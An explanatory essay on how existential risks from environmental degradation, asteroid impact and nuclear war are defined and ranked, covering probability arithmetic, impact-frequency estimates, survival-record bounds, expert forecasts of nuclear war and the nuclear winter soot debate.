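# How existential risk from environmental degradation is ranked against nuclear war and asteroid impact

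## What is being compared and in what units

Existential risks are threats that could end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Philosophers, physical scientists and forecasters have been listing them since about 2000, and some have tried to rank them. Most of the lists include nuclear war, the impact of a large asteroid or comet, and environmental degradation, which means human damage to climate, ecosystems, soils, water and oceans taken together. On many lists, environmental degradation covers only climate change.

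Published rankings of these risks differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, ranked nuclear holocaust second among sudden routes to extinction, asteroid or comet impact tenth and runaway global warming eleventh, though he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk from nuclear war and from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each over the next hundred years, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), and he puts the risk from asteroids far lower. A 2024 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security did not identify climate change as an existential risk, as the policy scholar Roger Pielke noted in *Global Existential Risks* (2024). Estimates of the time left vary even more, from a century, in one of the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings, to more than a billion years,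 in calculations of how long the Earth will stay habitable.

Some of the disagreement over how to rank these risks is about the risks themselves, but much of it arises because people count different outcomes, use different time periods, and assign the same deaths to different causes.

### Four outcomes under one word

Writers on the subject use "catastrophe" for at least four things. The mildest is death on a world scale, from which humanity recovers. Nobody has settled how many deaths qualify. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), a review written mostly at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, uses the death of 10% of the world's people as a rough threshold. The Homeland Security assessment cites a threshold of 25% in a passage on the health effects of climate change, which Pielke quotes. With 8 billion people alive,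 those thresholds are 800 million and 2 billion deaths, so a famine that killed 1 billion would be a global catastrophe only by the first.

Collapse is a lasting loss of population and social complexity across most of the world. Arnscheidt and colleagues define it in a way that is easier to check, as a rapid change in the global system that leaves it unable to meet most people's material needs. According to the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse is existential only if it is both global and irreversible, so a global collapse that people later reverse is only a global catastrophe. Bostrom wrote that one reason recovery might fail is that industrial society has already used up much of the easily reached coal, oil and ore, which a second industrial revolution might need. He added that surviving records of how the old technology worked would make rebuilding easier. Arnscheidt and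 colleagues treat the question of whether survivors would rebuild as open.

Extinction, the death of everyone, is a much higher bar than any of these. A hazard can lead on one outcome and trail on another because the chance of extinction is a product:

chance of extinction = chance that the event happens × chance that it kills everyone if it happens

Two hazards can be correctly ranked in either order, depending on whether the ranking uses the chance of mass death or the chance of extinction. In an invented example, hazard A has a 1 in 10 chance of happening this century. It would kill 2 billion people, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of then killing everyone else. Hazard B has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, but a 1 in 2 chance of killing everyone if it does. A is at least 10,000 times more likely to cause mass death, but B is five times more likely to cause extinction, at 1 in 200,000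 against 1 in a million.

Bostrom classed moderate global warming, threats to biodiversity and a world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable", meaning that humanity could recover from them or cope with them. He did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk either. He did not think any of these minor. They would rank high on a list of expected deaths, but they do not belong on his list of existential risks.

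### What counts as existential

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's *The precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and sorts such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a form with little or no value. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* distinguishes the risk, which is the chance of such an outcome, from the catastrophe, which is the outcome itself, because many writers blur the two.

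The word "potential" is a weak point in these definitions. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of humanity's potential be lost. Arnscheidt and colleagues mostly avoid the term "existential risk" because, they argue, nobody can apply it without first deciding how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes that humanity must go extinct eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe lies in going extinct too early. This affects how to read the billion-year figures, because the end of a habitable Earth would be an existential catastrophe only if it stopped humanity from fulfilling its potential.

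The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), defines "existential risk" only as the potential for human extinction. It defines "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale, without giving a numerical threshold. Under the Act, a collapse without recovery that falls short of extinction is therefore a global catastrophic risk, though broader definitions count it as existential.

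| Outcome | Bostrom and Ord | The 2022 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass death, then recovery | Not existential | Global catastrophic |
| Collapse, then recovery | Not existential | Global catastrophic |
| Collapse without recovery | Existential | Global catastrophic |
| Extinction | Existential | Existential |

A finding that climate change is "not existential" is therefore a weaker claim under the Act than under Ord's definition, because under the Act it leaves open whether climate change could cause civilisation to collapse permanently.

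### Direct risk and risk factors

Direct risk is the chance that a hazard causes an existential catastrophe by its own effects. A risk factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe from another cause. Suppose warming dries up a river that two nuclear powers share. They go to war over the water, and soot from their burning cities darkens the sky for years, causing a famine that nobody survives. On a list of direct risks, the whole loss is counted under nuclear war. Warming's contribution as a risk factor is the amount by which it raised the chance of that war.

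In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord uses a thought experiment to measure how much a factor contributes to existential risk. He imagines a button that removes the factor for the coming century and asks how far the total existential risk would fall. For climate change he guessed between 0.1% and 1%, compared with his estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the direct risk.

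Scores of this kind overlap, so they do not add up to the total risk. Suppose the two powers would fight only if the river ran dry and an arms treaty had also lapsed. Saving either the river or the treaty would prevent the war, so each is scored at the full risk of war, and the two scores add up to twice the actual risk. It is fair to compare a risk factor with a direct risk, but it is a mistake to sum a column that includes both.

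Ord is doubtful about scenarios in which two disasters combine, because two independent disasters that each have a 1 in 100 chance would happen together only 1 time in 10,000. In the same interview he sketched a case in which climate change has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming extreme and, if it does, makes some other danger ten times worse. For extinction by natural pandemic, which he puts at about 1 in 10,000 a century, this would add an indirect risk of roughly 1 in 22,000, much smaller than his figure for the direct risk from climate change. The same multiplier would add more risk to a larger danger, so a risk factor matters mostly through its effect on the biggest risks.

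Arnscheidt and colleagues expect the worst outcomes of climate change to arrive indirectly, through conflict, famine and mass displacement. Ord told 80,000 Hours that researchers at the Cambridge centre rate climate change as a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely for this sort of reason. His arithmetic is right for independent events, but hunger, migration and war depend partly on the climate, and the two sides would need to know how strongly. Ord calls his numbers very rough guesses, and Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a conceptual framework, which cannot settle how strong the dependence is.

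### Slow damage in a list of events

Soil loss, warming and ecosystem decline are hard to include in a list of events because, unlike a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, they don't happen on a particular date.

Ord dates a climate catastrophe by its point of no return. Convergence Analysis reports that his estimate for climate change over the next hundred years is the chance that disaster becomes unavoidable in that time, even if the deaths come much later. For nuclear war, the same hundred years covers the war itself. If people lock in a fatal degree of warming in 2090 and the last of them die in 2400, Ord's method counts this as a catastrophe of this century, while a forecaster asked about extinction by 2100 would score it as zero. The Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, requires each federal report to estimate risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for the likelihood that a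 threat occurs and for its consequences. "Likelihood of occurrence" is clear for an asteroid but hard to apply to erosion that is already under way.

People can also limit slow damage while it happens. Farmers change crops, governments cut emissions, and towns move uphill, so a projection of the outcome has to include these responses as well as the damage. Ord thinks adaptation to warming is likely for this reason. But slowness may also weaken the response. In *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, a talk that the Cambridge centre posted in 2019, the lawyer Karin Kuhlemann argued that complex, creeping problems get less money and attention than dramatic ones, and that people play them down or relabel them as something else. She thinks they may be more urgent. Her argument gives good reason to suspect that researchers have studied slow hazards too little, but neglect alone does not make a hazard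 more likely to end humanity.

The remaining difficulty is that slow damage often does the most harm through its effect on other risks. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues describe an ongoing criticism of the field's early habit of assessing large hazards one at a time. The critics want to split risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response, as specialists in ordinary disasters do. Environmental degradation would then fall into more than one category. Warming is a hazard. A food supply that depends on a few staple grains is a vulnerability, and it would worsen the famine if a nuclear war or an asteroid impact blocked sunlight.

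Without such a scheme, slow damage can go unranked, as it does in Bostrom's list. He separated sudden extinctions, which he called "bangs", from "crunches", in which human life goes on but never regains its potential. He put runaway warming among the bangs and "resource depletion or ecological destruction" among the crunches, where it has no rank against nuclear war or asteroids. His account of that crunch begins with some other cataclysm destroying the technology, after which the depleted planet hinders recovery, so the depletion is a risk factor in the terms used above. He left loss of biodiversity and air pollution off the list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to end humanity, and he judged crunches as a group much less probable than bangs. The low standing of slow damage therefore reflects both his probability judgments and his categories. Congress similarly gave "sudden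 and severe changes to the climate" as an example of a global threat and named no gradual kind of environmental decline.

### From a yearly rate to a waiting time

Some rankings give a chance per century, others a chance over 30 years, and popular accounts prefer a number of years left. One formula connects them. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Divide t years into n short steps. The chance of getting through one step is about 1 − ht/n, and the chance of getting through them all is (1 − ht/n)^n, which approaches e^(−ht) as the steps shrink. The chance that the event happens within t years is therefore

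1 − e^(−ht)

and the mean waiting time is 1/h.

If h is 0.001 a year, the chance of the event happening within a century is 9.5% and the mean wait is 1,000 years. The event has an even chance of happening within 693 years and a 37% chance of not happening within 1,000. When ht is small, the formula gives almost exactly ht, so multiplying the yearly rate by the number of years is accurate over short periods. Over long periods it greatly overstates the chance. At 1,000 years, it gives 100% instead of 63%.

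By the same formula, a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century is about 1 in 3,300 over 30 years, with a mean waiting time of about 100,000 years. All three figures describe the same risk, although the last sounds reassuring.

All of this assumes that h stays constant, so that every year in the period is equally dangerous. That assumption fails when damage accumulates and the rate rises. If the rate starts at zero and climbs steadily to 0.002 a year after a century, the chance over that century is again 9.5%, the same as for a constant 0.001. If the climb continues, the chance over two centuries is 33%, compared with 18% for the constant rate, so two hazards that tie in a hundred-year ranking can be far apart in a two-hundred-year one. The rate can also fall, if states disarm or emissions stop, and then 1/h at today's rate underestimates the expected wait. A physical limit, such as the date when a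 brighter Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, does not fit the formula, because the chance stays near zero for most of the period and then rises to near certainty.

A constant rate suits natural hazards best, and Ord uses one to set an upper limit on their risk. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 540 million, so the true risk must be far lower. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the record suggests a risk below 1 in 2,000 per century. Bostrom had already warned against taking comfort from such a record, because observers will always find that their own species has survived so far. Ord replies that people could have found themselves asking the question much earlier in their species' history, so the length of the record is still evidence. He concedes that some theories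 of how to reason about one's own existence would cause problems for parts of his argument.

The argument does not apply to human-made hazards. Ord thinks the current rate of warming may be unprecedented in the Earth's history, and nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, so their record is less than a century long.

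## Asteroid impact

Asteroid impact is the only one of the three hazards whose frequency scientists can estimate by counting. They can count the craters left by past impacts, and telescopes can find most of the large objects that might cause the next one. Most of the uncertainty is about how many people an impact would kill, which scientists cannot determine by counting.

### How often objects of each size hit the Earth

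The older way of estimating impact rates uses craters. Erosion has erased most of the Earth's, but the Moon's lava plains preserve craters from about the last 3 billion years. The number of craters of a given size, divided by the area and age of the surface, gives an average rate for the Moon. About 20 objects hit the Earth for every one that hits the Moon. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, took their impact rates from a curve based on lunar craters. The method also needs a rule for estimating an object's width from the width of its crater. By one such rule, an object 1 km across leaves a lunar crater about 20 km wide.

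Telescope surveys count near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Surveys miss many that are faint, fast or in the wrong part of the sky, so astronomers have to estimate how many. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2023) made this estimate for a telescope on Mount Lemmon in Arizona in *NEOMOD 2*. For more than 200,000 sets of images, they listed the known asteroids that should have been in view and checked which ones the survey's software had detected. If the software detects one in four objects of a certain brightness and orbit, the number detected is multiplied by four to estimate the real total.

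Brightness alone does not give an asteroid's size, because a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) therefore added an infrared space telescope's measurements of how much light 428 near-Earth objects reflect. The team had earlier estimated that there were 936 near-Earth objects larger than 1 km, assuming that they all reflect 14% of the light that reaches them. The new measurements lowered the estimate to 830, give or take 60.

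Orbital simulations suggest that each of these objects has roughly a 1 in 500 million chance of hitting the Earth in any year. One of them should hit every 570,000 to 660,000 years. For objects larger than 5 km, Nesvorný and colleagues found about 30 impacts per billion years. The number of lunar craters implied by their model falls roughly between two well-known crater counts.

Estimates agree less closely for smaller objects. Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that one larger than 140 m hits the Earth every 19,000 to 24,000 years. In the simulation behind *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), three of the 5 million simulated objects hit the Earth, which implies one impact every 11,000 years. Chance could explain most of the difference between the two estimates, since two hits would have given one impact every 17,000 years.

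The share of objects already found rises steeply with size. It is about 46% for those larger than 140 m (the average of several estimates in the 2025 paper) and about 95% for those larger than 1 km (the count Ord used in 2020). *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (Salotti, 2022) compares the catalogue with a standard formula for the number of near-Earth asteroids of each size. The formula predicts about five larger than 10 km, and astronomers know of four.

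| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 140 m | 11,000 to 24,000 years | About 46% |
| Over 1 km | 570,000 to 660,000 years | About 95% |
| Over 10 km | About 100 million years | Four known, about five predicted |

### The chance of a 10 km impact this century

The 10 km figure in the table comes from Hayden Planetarium's *Coming Attractions* (1997), which adapted it from a NASA study called the Spaceguard Survey. One impact per 100 million years is a 1 in 1 million chance per century. That would be the right figure for a particular century if nothing were known about it except the average rate.

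Astronomers can project the orbits of the asteroids they have found. According to Live Science's *'Planet killer' asteroids pose no threat to Earth*, Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues projected the orbits of the large ones 1,000 years ahead. The most dangerous, a 1.3 km asteroid called 1994 PC1, has a 0.00151% chance of passing inside the Moon's orbit in that time. Even if it did, it would be very unlikely to hit the Earth, which fills only about 1/3,600 of a disc as wide as the Moon's orbit.

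Some of the original risk came from long-period comets. These spend most of their time far beyond the planets, so a survey of near-Earth objects cannot show in advance that they will miss the Earth. Morrison and colleagues thought they hit the Earth less than a quarter as often as asteroids and short-period comets of the same energy. Taking the full quarter as a cautious figure, long-period comets account for a fifth of the original risk, or 1 in 5 million per century. If four of the five asteroids larger than 10 km are on safe orbits, a fifth of the asteroid risk remains. This adds about 1 in 6 million, for a total of about 1 in 3 million. The total would be about 1 in 5 million if asteroids accounted for all of the original risk. Finding the fifth asteroid, or showing that it does not exist, would not reduce the comet risk.

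The same correction lowers the chance of an impact by a 1 km object from about 1 in 6,000 per century to 1 in 120,000, which is also Ord's figure. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe from any asteroid or comet at 1 in 1,000,000.

In all these cases the estimated risk falls because astronomers learn the objects' orbits more precisely. The same happened publicly with the asteroid 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile discovered it in late 2024, and early orbit calculations gave it a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), the asteroid led the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue its first formal warning. More observations removed the risk to the Earth but left a 4.3% chance of a collision with the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026, and NASA (2026)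 then ruled out the lunar impact too. NASA expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km from the Moon and sees no significant risk to the Earth through the next century.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was never an existential risk, whatever its chance of impact, because it is only about 60 m wide, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4* (2026). A rocky object of that size could destroy a city. It carries about as much energy as the one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 and flattened a forest. The asteroid 1994 PC1 is far less likely to come close, but it has about 10,000 times the volume of 2024 YR4.

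### Impact winter

An asteroid's energy grows with the cube of its diameter, so one twice as wide carries about eight times the energy at the same speed. Even so, the blast from a large impact is regional. Morrison and colleagues estimate that an explosion of 100,000 megatons (the energy of 100 billion tonnes of TNT) would devastate everything within about 250 km. Tsunamis from an ocean impact would reach further, and dust would spread the effects of a large impact worldwide.

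The impact pulverises rock and throws part of it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within days. The finest particles spread round the world and block sunlight. Sulphur compounds and soot from fires add to the haze. The ground cools and plants grow slowly or not at all. This is an impact winter, and soot from cities burned in a nuclear war could have a similar effect.

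The best-known case is the Chicxulub impact, when an object about 10 km across struck what is now Mexico about 66 million years ago. More than 30 years ago, Morrison and colleagues estimated that the impact released over 100 million megatons of energy and left a crater about 200 km wide. Some 10 trillion tonnes of fine dust entered the stratosphere. Wildfires burned, the chemistry of the air and oceans changed, and the whole planet was probably dark for many months. Ecosystems on land collapsed, and most land species died out, including the dinosaurs.

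A much smaller impact could still ruin harvests. At 100,000 megatons, the dust would affect the climate about as much as the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, with crop losses across at least one region. At 1 million megatons, which a stony asteroid about 2 km wide would release, less than 1% of sunlight would get through, causing freezing and crop failure worldwide. Impacts well below that energy would still cause starvation, because a drop of a few degrees lasting many months would cut yields sharply, and few countries store a year's worth of food.

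### What size would end civilisation

Physicists can roughly estimate how much dust an asteroid impact would raise and how much the climate would cool. The number of deaths is harder to estimate because it depends on food stocks, trade and whether governments keep working, and nobody has observed a modern society under that kind of strain.

Morrison and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of the world's people. They put the threshold at an asteroid about 1.5 km across, with a range from just under 1 km to just under 4 km. They thought such an impact would probably destabilise civilisation without threatening the species. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gave a higher best estimate of 3 km. Chapman (2003), in *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, wrote that an asteroid of that size might kill a billion people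 or more and bring a new Dark Age.

Estimates of the size needed to cause human extinction are further apart. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) considers the case in which only objects larger than 5 km could do so. Salotti expects people in some places to survive the impact of a 10 km object and puts the threshold for extinction at 100 km. An impact of that size would boil the top 200 m of the oceans and kill everything on the surface. For global catastrophe, rather than extinction, the risk researcher Seth Baum proposes that an object as small as 100 m might be enough.

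| Suggested threshold | Outcome | Average time between impacts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | Possible global catastrophe | About 14,000 years |
| 1.5 km | Death of a quarter of humanity | About 2 million years |
| 3 km | Global catastrophe, perhaps a Dark Age | About 9 million years |
| 5 km | Possible extinction | About 33 million years |
| 100 km | Almost certain extinction | About 30 billion years |

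The last interval in the table comes from Salotti. The others follow from counts by Nesvorný and colleagues, with interpolation for the 1.5 km and 3 km rows. The longest interval is about 2 million times the shortest, but the two estimates for 140 m objects differ only by a factor of about two.

Salotti's threshold is best read as an upper limit on the size of impact needed for human extinction. He chose an impact that would leave nowhere on the surface to survive, but people could also die out through famine and disorder after a far smaller one. The choice of threshold greatly affects the ranking. He puts the chance of a 100 km comet hitting in the next hundred years at about 2 in a trillion. If a 10 km object were enough to kill everyone, the chance would be the 1 in 3 million worked out above, more than 100,000 times higher. If a 10 km impact had a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone, the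 risk would be 1 in 30 million.

Official models do not settle the matter. Global effects are the largest hazard in a NASA team's risk assessments, yet in conference slides Mathias (2019) described the team's model of them as "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics". Baum (2018), in *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*, found that research dealt mainly with physical and environmental effects and entirely omitted some human consequences, such as a nuclear war that begins when someone mistakes an exploding asteroid for an attack. In that case the asteroid would be a risk factor for nuclear war, and even a small one could be enough. Morrison and colleagues had raised the same worry in 1993, noting that surveillance satellites can recognise natural explosions but that many countries with new nuclear weapons lack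 the data.

Baum argues that asteroid collision is probably the global catastrophic risk that researchers understand best, so if its consequences are this uncertain, those of nuclear war and pandemics must be too.

### The argument from survival

Ord uses humanity's survival record to set an upper limit on natural extinction risk without needing to know what a particular asteroid impact would do. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used about 200,000 years of that record to bound the risk from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones.

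"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" assumes a constant annual risk of extinction and estimates how high it could be, given that humans have survived for 200,000 years. At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is one in a million, so the paper treats higher rates as all but ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, and the paper describes rates below that as likely. These figures are the probability of surviving 200,000 years at a given rate. Working out how probable each rate is also requires a judgment about which rates were plausible before considering that survival.

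The yearly bounds of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 are equivalent to about 1 in 140 and 1 in 870 per century. Both are higher than Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war or for climate change, so the 200,000-year record alone does not show that natural risks are smaller than human-made ones. The genus *Homo* has lasted about 2 million years, which gives a tighter bound of 1 in 870,000 a year by the one-in-ten standard, or 1 in 8,700 per century. Counting large asteroids gives a much lower figure for their risk than any of these.

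Bostrom warns that observers will always find that their own species has survived. This warning matters most if a species needs a very long time to develop science, because any species that studies its own past will then find a long one, even if most such species go extinct early.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. In the simplest, early humans become capable of science through a single chance step, which is equally likely in any year. The strict bound rises by a factor of only about 1.2, however improbable the step is, because if extinction came quickly, the few species that reached science before dying out would have reached it unusually early. For example, if species typically lasted 1,000 years and the step took a million years on average, those few would still have a record of only about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of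 a low extinction rate.

The defence fails if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If no species could develop it in less than 200,000 years, humanity's survival for that long would not be evidence of a low extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, since chance affects almost every biological and cultural process. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is good evidence that the timing of art and tools varied, but weaker evidence that writing or science could have come much earlier. They also checked the bound against data that this selection bias should affect less. Mammal species in the fossil record went extinct at rates of at most about 1.8 per million species-years, well below the bound.

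### Baum's objection

Baum accepts that the record makes frequent, unsurvivable natural hazards unlikely. In later work he objects that it reveals little about the danger to modern civilisation, because it covers only extinction. Civilisation in any form is about 10,000 years old, and a global one is far younger, so for most of the 200,000 years there was no civilisation to collapse. An impact that ruined harvests for two years might have killed many hunter-gatherers and left the rest living much as before. Today it would disrupt cities that depend on distant farms, fuel and finance.

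The impact counts strengthen his point. Objects larger than 1 km hit Earth about once every 600,000 years, so there is only about a 30% chance that one has struck since *Homo sapiens* appeared. The species' survival is evidence that such impacts are rare, which astronomers already knew, but it is very weak evidence that people could live through one.

Modern society also has advantages. There are far more people, spread over far more of the planet, and they can store food and perhaps deflect an asteroid they find in time. Baum allows that some natural risks may have fallen for such reasons and others may have risen, but he does not estimate the overall change.

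Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge part of the same limit. Their bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined, and they mention an asteroid mistaken for a nuclear attack as an example of how modern conditions could make a natural risk worse. They add that if human activity pushed a natural risk to more than twice the bound, most of that risk would come from human circumstances. By that reasoning, the extra deaths would count as human-made risk, whereas Baum would rather drop the division between natural and human-made risks.

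They still differ on how important collapse is. The long record covers extinction, which is most of what matters if survivors of a collapse would almost always rebuild. If survivors often would not rebuild, the record leaves out much of the existential risk from asteroids. Baum treats the chance of recovery as unknown.

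## Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, so researchers split the risk into steps instead of counting past cases. A nuclear war has to start and burn many cities. Soot from the fires has to rise above the rain, where it can block sunlight for years. The ground has to cool enough to ruin harvests, the famine has to kill most of humanity, and the survivors then have to die out or fail to rebuild. The existential risk is the product of the chances of these steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. Scientists know a good deal about how much a given mass of soot would cool the Earth, but very little about whether the survivors would die out or fail to rebuild.

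### The chance of war

False alarms have shown how a war could start by mistake. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live US warning system, and screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that it was a false alarm and reported it as one.

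Such cases are hard to turn into a probability, because that would take a count of all the alarms, including the secret ones, and an estimate of the chance that each would have ended in a launch. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too.

The 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki without another nuclear attack are also weak evidence. If the risk were a constant 1% a year, the chance of going that long without an attack would be 44%. At 2.8% a year it would still be 10%, so the record is strong evidence only against higher rates.

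Most estimates therefore come from asking people. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of specialists, covered 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Respondents estimated the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the US public gave 10%. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%.

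Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys and converted the answers to yearly rates. The table shows two of these surveys alongside the 2024 results, which are converted in the same way.

| Who answered | Event | Median chance | Rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
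| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | About 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | About 0.05% |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences between the questions, since a single bomb would have counted under the 2005 one. If the 2024 rates stayed constant, the chance over a century of a war that killed more than 10 million people would be about 22% by the experts' estimate and 5% by the superforecasters'. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, and its experts gave a rate of about 0.11% a year, lower than that of the 2024 experts.

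Forecasters who gave higher estimates in the 2024 survey cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control treaties. Those who gave lower estimates cited the absence of nuclear war since 1945 and leaders' fear of retaliation. Some doubted that a war would kill 10 million people unless both sides attacked major cities.

The survey also asked how particular events would change the risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would triple the risk, but the experts put the chance of that at only 5%. An accidental nuclear explosion would not change the median forecast. About 15% of participants would lower theirs, and some argued that an accident might frighten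 governments into taking more care.

The median expert gave a 1.3% chance, and the median superforecaster a 0.1% chance, that some state would launch nuclear weapons before 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack. Forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 project, thought an accident or false alarm was the most likely route to nuclear escalation. They put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%, higher than the yearly rate implied by the 2024 experts' forecasts for a less extreme outcome.

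It is unclear whether the experts or the superforecasters are more accurate. Most of the evidence that some people forecast better than chance comes from questions that resolve within six months, and few of the experts in the 2024 survey came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The fivefold gap between the two groups' estimates is a reasonable minimum for the uncertainty in this step.

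### The size of the war

The world's arsenals peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and have since fallen to about 12,500, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of its possible causes. The United States and Russia hold nearly nine in ten of them.

The standard scenario for a US-Russian nuclear war comes from Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*. In this scenario, 4,400 weapons, each with the energy of 100,000 tonnes of TNT, explode over cities, and the fires put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Coupe and colleagues call the number, power and targets of the weapons the greatest uncertainty in the subject, and one that research cannot reduce.

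Later reviewers have preferred scenarios with smaller wars. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of the science requested by Congress, proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with warhead counts of 2,000, 400, 150 and 1. It noted that some earlier studies assumed countries would fire their entire arsenals, whereas military practice suggests they would fire about half.

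The committee's largest war uses less than half as many weapons as the standard scenario, but it would not necessarily produce less than half the soot, because soot depends on what burns. A warhead that hits a missile silo in open farmland starts a much smaller fire than one that hits a crowded city. In one set of scenarios, 500 weapons on Indian and Pakistani cities produce 47 million tonnes of soot, nearly a third as much as 4,400 weapons in a war among larger powers.

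### Whether the soot would get high enough

Outside the tropics, the stratosphere begins roughly 12 km up, and no rain would wash the soot out there. An ordinary fire does not carry much smoke that high. A firestorm might, because many fires merge and drive a single powerful column of hot air.

Once soot is near the stratosphere, sunlight helps lift it. The black particles absorb light and warm the air around them, which rises. Scientists observed this in 2017, when smoke from a forest fire in British Columbia climbed from about 12 km to above 20 km within a few weeks.

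The disagreement is about the fires. Coupe and colleagues started their simulation with the soot already in the upper air and calculated what followed, without simulating the burning cities. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, tried to model the fires too. They simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty bombs of roughly the Hiroshima size. Earlier studies had assumed that such a war would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper air. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes, and nearly all of it stayed below 12 km, where rain soon removed it. None of the Los Alamos simulations produced a nuclear winter.

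When the Los Alamos team simulated the full 5 million tonnes of soot at the height other researchers had assumed, they found similar cooling. The two groups therefore broadly agree about how high-altitude soot affects the climate. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares their work, they disagree about the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

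The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues, who had published some of the original estimates, objected that the Los Alamos model had too little fuel and too much wind, stopped too soon, and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019). They ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel, said their winds were below the level that prevents a firestorm, and defended the short runs by arguing that the soot most able to rise does so early. They conceded that no firestorm had formed in their original simulation and that the effect of condensation needed more research. But they thought firestorms unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

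*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, simulated fires with different amounts of fuel. When 10 kg burned per square metre, the soot soon left the air and had no effect on global climate. When 160 kg burned per square metre, in 100 fires that behaved like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the ground. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

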